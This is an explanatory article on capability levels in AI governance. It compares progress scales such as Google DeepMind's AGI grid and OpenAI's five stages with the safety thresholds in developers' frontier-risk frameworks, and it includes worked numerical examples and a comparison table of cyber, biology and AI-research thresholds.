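# Capability levels in AI governance: grading frontier models to track progress and set thresholds

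## What a capability level is and what it is used for

A capability level is a named grade on an ordered scale of what an AI model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), it limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Several of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models now grade them by some form of capability level. Researchers have proposed their own scales, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and contain the most serious risks. The word "level" means rather different things in these settings.

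### The five parts of a level

A grade like Astra's has five parts: an ability, a cut-off where the level begins, a test, someone who decides, and a consequence. The ability here is breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the cut-off for its Critical level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers ("zero-days") across many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

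To grade a model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set beforehand that suggest the model may have reached a level. It can also do slower tests, such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, and OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendations. If a model is graded Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. At "High", the level below, it requires security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release.

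Who decides the grade matters a good deal, because the scores alone do not determine it. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Two panels could therefore follow the rules and still grade the same results differently.

Many published levels lack at least one of the five parts. In 2024 OpenAI shared with its staff a ladder of five stages, from "Chatbots" to "Organizations". As reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, each stage has a name and a one-line description, but no cut-off, test or consequence. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" would be as hard to define as the vaguer terms it replaced. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) define cut-offs as percentiles of skilled adults, but they concede that nobody can place a system unambiguously until there is a standard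 set of tasks to measure it on.

Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers name their thresholds and say what they will do at each, have gaps too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies. Google DeepMind's cyber level begins where a model gives enough "uplift" (how much better people do at a task with the model than without it) to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", but the wording gives no figure for "severe". Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons but no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model had reached them. It has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower one.

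In cybersecurity Anthropic has no threshold at all, and a pair of releases in April 2026 shows the effect. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. OpenAI graded its model High and introduced safeguards and a programme of restricted access. The more capable model set off nothing in Anthropic's policy, as Anterola and colleagues point out, because the policy had nothing to set off. (A company can of course take precautions that its policy does not demand.)

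Sometimes a policy defines a level without specifying the safeguards it requires. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't yet say what those are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes this gap and adds that the policy gives no details of the tests. In the same revision, OpenAI deleted two lower levels, "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work.

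The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined one threshold more exactly, as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A model that reached this threshold needed tighter security and stricter conditions for release. The tasks may not have been the right ones, but an outsider could see what would count as crossing the threshold.

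### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitBench, for example, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, so a model twice as skilled would get the same score. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

OpenAI also worried that the score was contaminated, because the model might have seen the problems or their solutions during training. So it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Replacing a test that has become less informative restores some of the information, but scores on the new set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

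Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained to decline requests for help with hacking will score near zero on a hacking test, however capable it is, so OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses. Anthropic's 2023 policy went further and counted an ability as present if extra work costing less than 1% as much as the original training would bring it out. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a better technique.

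The harness (or "scaffold") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and turns during a test. A model that can only write text has to guess whether its attack program works. The same model in a harness with a command line and fifty attempts can run the program, read the error message and try again. It may score far higher even though the model itself hasn't changed. A test therefore grades a model together with its harness and the effort that went into elicitation, although the published level usually carries only the model's name.

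### Two families and three uses

There are two kinds of capability levels. A progress scale is a set of levels meant to show how far AI has come towards general or superhuman ability. OpenAI's five stages and the scheme of Morris and colleagues are both progress scales. The Morris scheme is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A capability threshold is a level at which a stated consequence follows, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. High and Critical are thresholds. The first levels in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic described as having an "if-then" structure, were also thresholds.

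A progress scale is meant to locate a system, so it needs levels across the whole range of ability, including levels that require no one to act. A set of thresholds needs a level only where conduct should change, which is why OpenAI could remove "low" and "medium" without losing anything. Progress scales also tend to be broader than thresholds, so a model's place on one is a poor guide to its place on the other. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before it acquires sound ethical reasoning. Such a system could rank low on a scale of general ability and already have crossed a threshold for chemical weapons.

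The consequences of grading a model wrongly also differ. An error on a progress scale misinforms people, while an error about whether a model has crossed a threshold may lead to a dangerous model being released without protection. The two families overlap somewhat, because Morris and colleagues intend eventually to attach particular risks to each of their levels.

People use both kinds of level in internal decisions, in communication with investors and in external standards. Internally, a company may use them to decide whether to hold back a release or tighten its security. For investors, a numbered stage is short enough to fit in a pitch or prospectus, and a move to the next stage looks like progress whether or not anyone has defined the stages. External standards include the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks,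 and legal duties have followed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

A definition may be precise enough for one use but not for another. Executives who can ask the testers what they meant may get by with a loose description, but an auditor or a court needs the cut-off and the test in writing.

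### Capability, risk and computing power

Two other kinds of limit are easy to confuse with a capability threshold. One is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and size of harm, whatever capability produces it. Anterola and colleagues compute the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. In an invented case with 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, an increase of $40 million. If the developer then restricts access so that only a tenth of the attackers can use the model, the added harm falls to about $4 million, even though the model's capabilities are unchanged.

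A capability threshold would treat the last two situations the same, whereas a risk threshold might forbid one and allow the other. For the same reason, as Anterola and colleagues observe, a model can meet OpenAI's High cyber level, which depends on what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which depends on added harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use harm to define catastrophic risk, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The drawback of risk thresholds is that someone has to estimate the number of attackers and their chances of success, and the evidence for such figures is thin.

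A limit on training compute is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, rather than on the model's abilities or the harm it could do. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover it.

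A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, when no capability test can be run. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and it may be becoming a weaker one. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could lead to new capabilities with less training than before.

### What the borrowed scales grade

AI levels took their form from two older schemes. One is the levels of driving automation, which Morris and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own levels and which Axios likened to OpenAI's five stages. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the driving levels in January 2014. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and divide the work of driving between a person and a machine. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the human watches the road. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, but the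 human must take over on request. At Level 4, the system can handle the driving even if the human does not respond, though only in some conditions.

In the current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the level depends on the roles that the design assigns to the driver and the system, not on what happens on the road or how well the car drives. A driver who stops paying attention under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. A shuttle that drives itself slowly around a closed campus may be Level 4, while a car that handles a busy motorway under its owner's supervision is Level 2, but this doesn't mean the shuttle has better software. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. SAE's summary of the original standard, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather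 than normative and technical rather than legal".

The other scheme comes from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic's 2023 policy modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's four biosafety levels, which grade containment. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office, a laboratory at the first level needs no special equipment. At the third, air must flow inward from the corridor, and at the fourth, staff work in an isolated zone and in some laboratories wear air-supplied suits. Staff choose the level by assessing the risk of the organism and the planned procedure together. A separate classification sorts the organisms themselves into risk groups, which do not match the biosafety levels one for one.

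The first version of Anthropic's policy explains in a footnote that a safety level refers primarily to a set of protective measures, and that "ASL-3 model" is a colloquial term for a model whose abilities call for the third set. Another footnote allows a model to drop a level if society's defences improve, which would be very odd if the levels graded intelligence rather than containment. Anthropic also conceded that the analogy with biosafety levels breaks down at the higher levels, because the top biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, while the upper AI levels concerned systems that nobody had yet built.

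Both older schemes grade things that are comparatively easy to check, and neither grades intelligence. An engineer can tell from a car's design who is supposed to be watching the road, and an inspector can see which way the air flows. An AI scale that ranks "reasoning" or "agency" also uses numbered levels, but those qualities are harder to inspect, so the scale doesn't gain the older schemes' credibility by copying their format.

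There are four positions on what to do with capability levels. Some people want a common scale of progress. Others, including several leading developers, want each company to write its own thresholds for triggering safeguards. A third group wants limits shared by all developers, and a fourth would base duties on something other than capability, such as expected harm, computing power or company size. They disagree about whether reasoning and agency can be graded at all, and whether a developer can show that a model is below a threshold. They also disagree about whether thresholds bind the companies that write them and what, if anything, investors can learn from a level.

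## The case for a common scale of progress

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023 two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that chatbots already qualified because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a very wide range of tasks. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard that the chatbots of 2023 were far from meeting. On the scale created by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the first view fits level 1 ("Emerging AGI") and the second comes closest to level 4 ("Exceptional AGI"). Both sides could accept those placements and would then be arguing about how far level 1 is from level 4, which is a question about what machines can do.

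Morris and colleagues expect a common scale to help people compare models, assess their risks and write clear criteria into policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar case for his company's own levels. In November 2024 he said the question of whether a system is AGI had become "too coarse", as Sun (2025) reported. Two months later he said he hoped the levels would give "some more specific grounding" on how progress was going, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He conceded that one could find people who would call any of OpenAI's five levels AGI.

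The policy researcher Helen Toner explains why the term "AGI" is no longer useful. While every system fell far short of general intelligence, the term only had to indicate a rough direction. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two listeners will picture quite different things. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" only days after Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* recounts. Toner's argument is a good reason to drop the term, but it doesn't by itself favour a scale, since one could also just name the ability in question.

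### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should cover both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them). This is their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because a model that will attempt any sum but often gets it wrong is general but does not perform well enough. The tasks should be cognitive and include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI does not require one.

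The fourth principle is to grade systems on what they could do, whether or not they are deployed. If a system could replace a worker, it shouldn't matter that a law or a union prevents it. The fifth is "ecological validity", which means choosing tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically. The last principle is to define several levels of progress instead of a single endpoint.

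The grid comes from the second and sixth principles. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
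| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Levels 2 to 4 compare a model with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English prose, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers, so people who speak no English don't lower the average. A general system reaches a level when it meets the cut-off on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which put them at level 1 overall. Those placements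 are now out of date, but a 2025 revision of the paper kept the old examples, though it renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso".

A system's level depends heavily on how testers define "most" and which tasks they include. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks: 99, 95, 95, 92, 90, 60, 55, 40, 30 and 10. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks and the 90th on five. If "most" means more than half, the system is Competent and just misses Expert. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, it isn't even Competent. If testers use the first definition but drop the weakest task, the system reaches the 90th percentile on five tasks out of nine and becomes Expert, although the system itself hasn't changed.

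Morris and colleagues know this. They don't set the proportion, but they expect it to be very high, though somewhat below 100% because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also don't propose a benchmark, because they consider the work too complex and think it needs people from many organisations and disciplines. The benchmark they describe would need to test language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the ability to learn, and include some tasks open-ended enough to need human judges. It would also need to be a "living" benchmark, with an agreed procedure for adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do.

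On such a benchmark, it would be easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. A tester can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but to confirm one, testers would keep adding tasks until the remaining failures were too odd to matter. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. This could matter more over time, because if skilled adults work with AI, the 50th percentile rises with each generation of models, and a system could fall to a lower level without getting any worse.

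The principles in "Levels of AGI" are in some tension with its examples. The paper estimates that DALL-E 2, an image generator, was an Expert system in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. It concludes that benchmarks should approximate performance in use, but its fourth principle is to count potential. Testing performance in use requires ordinary users, while testing potential requires experts at eliciting a model's best work, so a model could get a different level from each test.

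Autonomy has a separate six-level scale: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. It describes how people choose to work with a system. At the consultant level, for instance, the AI summarises documents when someone asks, while at the expert level it leads the work and the human guides it or does parts of it. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. A driving school, for example, might prefer a car without automation even after fully self-driving cars are common. Morris and colleagues guessed that full autonomy would probably require level 4 or 5 of general ability, but the grid doesn't depend on that guess because it rates capability and autonomy separately.

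### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI put ability and autonomy on the same scale. Its senior leaders drew up five levels and presented them to staff in July 2024, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. They called the scale a work in progress and planned to gather comments from employees, investors and the board. On 23 July the company posted on X that it was "developing levels to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and would share more soon, as Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) reported. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a fuller version.

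The press reported two versions of the level definitions, and they differ in strength. The short version lists chatbots, with conversational language; reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. In the fuller version, which NDTV carried, a reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. An agent can spend several days taking actions for a user, and an innovator comes up with innovations itself, which is considerably harder than aiding in invention.

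Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that none of OpenAI's levels mentions AGI, although the company presented them as a way to track progress towards it. AGI might be reached at level 5, at level 4 when an AI helps to cure cancer, or at a level 6 not yet on the list. The scale also omits superintelligence, which has a cell in Google DeepMind's grid.

At the July meeting, OpenAI's leaders put the company at level 1 and about to reach level 2. OpenAI then released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. On 18 September 2024, Altman said that o1 was taking OpenAI from level 1 to the beginning of level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). About two weeks later, at the company's developer conference, he was more definite, saying "we clearly got to level two with O1" and that he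 expected level 3 "in the not distant future".

The conference remarks appear in the transcript of the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*. Its commentator was inclined to agree with Altman, because it had become easier to find a reasoning problem that o1 solved and an educated adult failed than the reverse. That may well have been true, but an educated adult is a lower standard than a person with a doctorate. He also mentioned a test of scientific programming on which o1's preview version scored 7.7%, but set it aside as more suitable for level 4. Because no level had an official test, a sceptic could just as reasonably have counted the result against level 2.

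The claim about o1 seems to be the last time OpenAI clearly said it had reached one of the five levels. Altman was still explaining the scale in January 2025, but the company has since used other measures, at least in public. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. These are also stages, but they cover one occupation and are hard to place on the old scale. The intern carries out tasks for someone, like an agent, and contributes to research, like an innovator, but only under direction.

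### The problem of order

A numbered scale implies that a system at level 4 has already passed level 3. Google DeepMind's performance levels use percentile cut-offs, which guarantee this because anyone at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. The testers' choice of tasks can move a system up or down, but it doesn't change the order of the levels.

OpenAI's levels don't guarantee that a system that meets one level also meets those below it. Reasoning is an ability, acting for days on someone's behalf is a degree of autonomy, and doing the work of an organization is an economic role. Neither people nor machines acquire these in that order. A good personal assistant can run someone's affairs for a week without doctorate-level education. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surely aids in invention but can't hold a conversation, so it meets the one-line definition of level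 4 but not that of level 1.

The best defence of the order is that it was a forecast about general-purpose models, not a logical claim. Altman said in September 2024 that the most exciting thing about level 2 was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". This is plausible, since a model that can't plan will make a poor agent. But it only shows that some reasoning comes before much agency, while a scale requires each level to be more or less complete before the next begins.

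GPT-6 Astra is a good test case. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If that is right, and if new mathematics counts as invention, Astra meets the one-line definition of a level 4 innovator.

Its record as an agent is more uneven. OpenAI says that Astra can fill in forms, update records and install software largely on its own once it has a goal. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating workflows of several steps. The OSWorld tasks took it about 40 minutes each, an improvement on its predecessor's 75, but tasks that short can't show whether a model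 can work unsupervised for several days, as the fuller description of level 3 requires.

Astra's level depends on how the levels are defined and applied. If a model belongs at the highest level of which it can do any part, Astra is at level 4. If it must complete each level before moving to the next, and level 3 means several days of dependable work, these results leave it at level 2. Under the one-line wording, "systems that can take actions", Astra easily passes level 3 and no longer seems to have skipped a level, but that wording leaves out most of the content of level 3.

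A score of 41.4% could be respectable for an office worker, but OpenAI's definition of its third level doesn't include a human standard to compare it with. OpenAI could fix the definition by specifying a task length and a success rate. Astra's level would then depend on the required success rate, much as its level in Google DeepMind's grid depends on the meaning of "most".

### Profiles of ability

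If abilities don't rise together, one response is to report each ability separately instead of assigning a single level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors, does this. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists built from the correlations between people's scores on many tests. It takes ten areas of ability from the theory, each worth up to ten points, and scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

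| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose from 27 to 57, but both models scored zero for storing memories. Neither could keep learning from experience and retain what it had learned, and the totals alone don't show this. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could in principle score 90 without any ability to store memories, and would then work like a person with amnesia. They add that developers can partly hide the weakness by giving a model very long inputs, which let it consult a record of what happened without remembering any of it.

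The total also depends on weighting all ten areas equally. If storing memories were worth 20 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score about 51. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to reward breadth, but no fact about intelligence requires it.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) moved in the same direction. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, metacognition and social cognition. Testers run a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls in the range of human results. This supplies much of what the 2023 grid lacked, but with a different reference group. The typical adult can't write a computer program, so a model at the 50th percentile of all adults in programming may be useless, while one at the 50th percentile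 of programmers could do a programmer's job. A "human-level" result in the new framework is therefore not equivalent to a Competent rating in the old one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compromised in its AI Capability Indicators (2025) by keeping numbered levels but using nine separate scales. Each runs from 1 to 5, with level 5 close to full human ability. The scales include robotic intelligence and the manipulation of objects, which Morris and colleagues would leave out of a definition of AGI. Including them makes sense because a ministry that wants to know which jobs AI might change has to consider warehouses and kitchens as well as offices. The OECD's experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but these ratings, too, are now historical.

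Defenders of a single scale can accept nearly all of this. Morris and colleagues never claimed that a level fully describes a model. They expected general systems to perform better at some tasks than others, and they recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels in each model's documentation. In their view, a single level summarizes the evidence in that profile.

Supporters of a common scale can also point out that profiles often fail to rank models. If one model is better at mathematics and another at remembering what its users told it last week, readers can't tell from a table of scores which is further along without deciding how much each ability matters. Publishing a scale means choosing those weights once, in the open, instead of leaving every reader to choose them privately. Despite their warnings, Hendrycks and colleagues also published a total score.

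Coordination is another argument for a common scale. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies can't hold one another to such limits unless they agree on what a step is, and with ten scores per model they could dispute all ten. A single scale would reduce disputes, but only if its levels are in order and come with a test. OpenAI's five levels meet neither condition. Google DeepMind ordered the levels in its grid but left the test for others to build.

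## The case for thresholds that trigger safeguards

To guard against a model's misuse, a company has to name a dangerous ability, test for it, and have protections in place by the time a model acquires it. It doesn't need to know how close the model is to general intelligence. In September 2023, the nonprofit evaluator now called METR promoted this approach under the name "responsible scaling policy". A developer with such a policy states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would stop deploying models or scaling them up until the protections improved.

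Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the idea an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay development or release if it needs more time to build them. In one of his examples, X is the ability to walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is the safeguards that stop ordinary users from easily getting that help.

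### The if-then argument

The argument assumes that how dangerous a model is depends on more than its abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. But safeguards have drawbacks. A filter for weapons-related requests uses computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists' requests, and strict security slows down the researchers who work under it.

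Delay may be the greatest burden that safeguards place on a developer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial training stage, for its latest model by at least six weeks while it improved security and alignment. He called this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back some releases because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Most such delays would be unnecessary if a developer imposed them on every model, and waiting for an accident would avoid them only until the accident happened. Under an if-then rule, the developer accepts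 delays when a model becomes capable enough to need the protection.

People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still accept a rule that requires safeguards only once a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. Suppose that safeguards against biological misuse cost $200 million (the figures here are invented). One executive thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's model will need them, and another thinks the chance is 5%. If the company builds them now, the sceptic thinks it is probably wasting the money. If it promises to build them only when a model crosses the threshold, she expects the promise to cost $10 million on average. Her colleague expects it to cost $120 million, but he also thinks the company will probably need the protection.

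People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive still have to agree on the test. If sceptics think a model's high score on a biology exam shows little about weapons, the two sides will argue about evidence instead of dates. Somebody also has to pay for the testing, whether or not it finds anything. Still, experts can examine a test today, which they can't do with a forecast.

A rule written before a model is trained should also be harder to bend, because nobody yet knows whose product launch it will delay. Once a company has a finished model that is ahead of a competitor's, it is tempted to treat any doubtful test result as a reason to release the model. Publishing the rule doesn't remove that temptation, but it lets employees, journalists and rivals compare what the company does with what it promised.

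The rule was still this simple in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic also wanted its approach to be "exportable", and to some extent it was. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

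Karnofsky has since moved away from the strict version. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, he supported Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to replace many specific commitments with aspirational goals, and now considers the older strategy a mistake. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments, according to the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Writing a rule early helps only if the company finds it hard to change later.

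### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it would tell whether a model had crossed a threshold or was getting close. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

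The signatories accepted the same if-then structure, but the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. A company can define them by capability, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. It also decides what counts as intolerable, though it should seek advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

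### How three companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases three frameworks. Anthropic's entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework is a separate document about legal compliance, and the company still used the High and Critical levels when it graded Astra that September. Google DeepMind's entries come from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", meaning levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it.

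| Area and level | Where the level begins | Stated comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | | | |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
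| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Implied by "uplift", with no date | Tighter security; a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release |
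| **Cyber** | | | |
| Anthropic | No threshold | None | Nothing under this policy |
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None | As for biology |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days across many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | None | As for biology |
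| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Implied by "uplift", with no date | As for biology |
| **AI research** | | | |
| Anthropic | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part through automation | Progress without significant help from AI | Security projects, logging of critical AI development work, alignment tests, outside review |
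| OpenAI, High | Equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Its researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt, as above |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Has substantially sped up AI progress, for example by a factor of two | Progress from 2020 to 2024 | Tighter security; a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
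| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A human team | As above, with stronger security |

In biology, Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds are similar. Both concern an amateur with some scientific training who wants to make a weapon that already exists. CB-2 concerns a programme that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but lacks one of the few hundred or so people in the world who could guide the design of a new agent. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for that person and the resulting weapon could cause harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Under the earlier threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a model had only to give such a team significant help, but the potential harm had to be far beyond that of Covid-19.

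To decide whether a model "helps", a tester has to compare it with what the person would have had otherwise. This baseline, shown in the third column, can stay fixed or move. If novices complete some step in making a weapon 10% of the time without AI, and each of five successive models raises their success rate by four percentage points, the fifth model adds 20 points over the tools of 2021 but only four over the fourth model. No model would reach a threshold of 15 points if each were compared only with the one before it. OpenAI's date and Anthropic's "as of 2023" prevent this by fixing the baseline. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the choice of baseline to whoever applies it.

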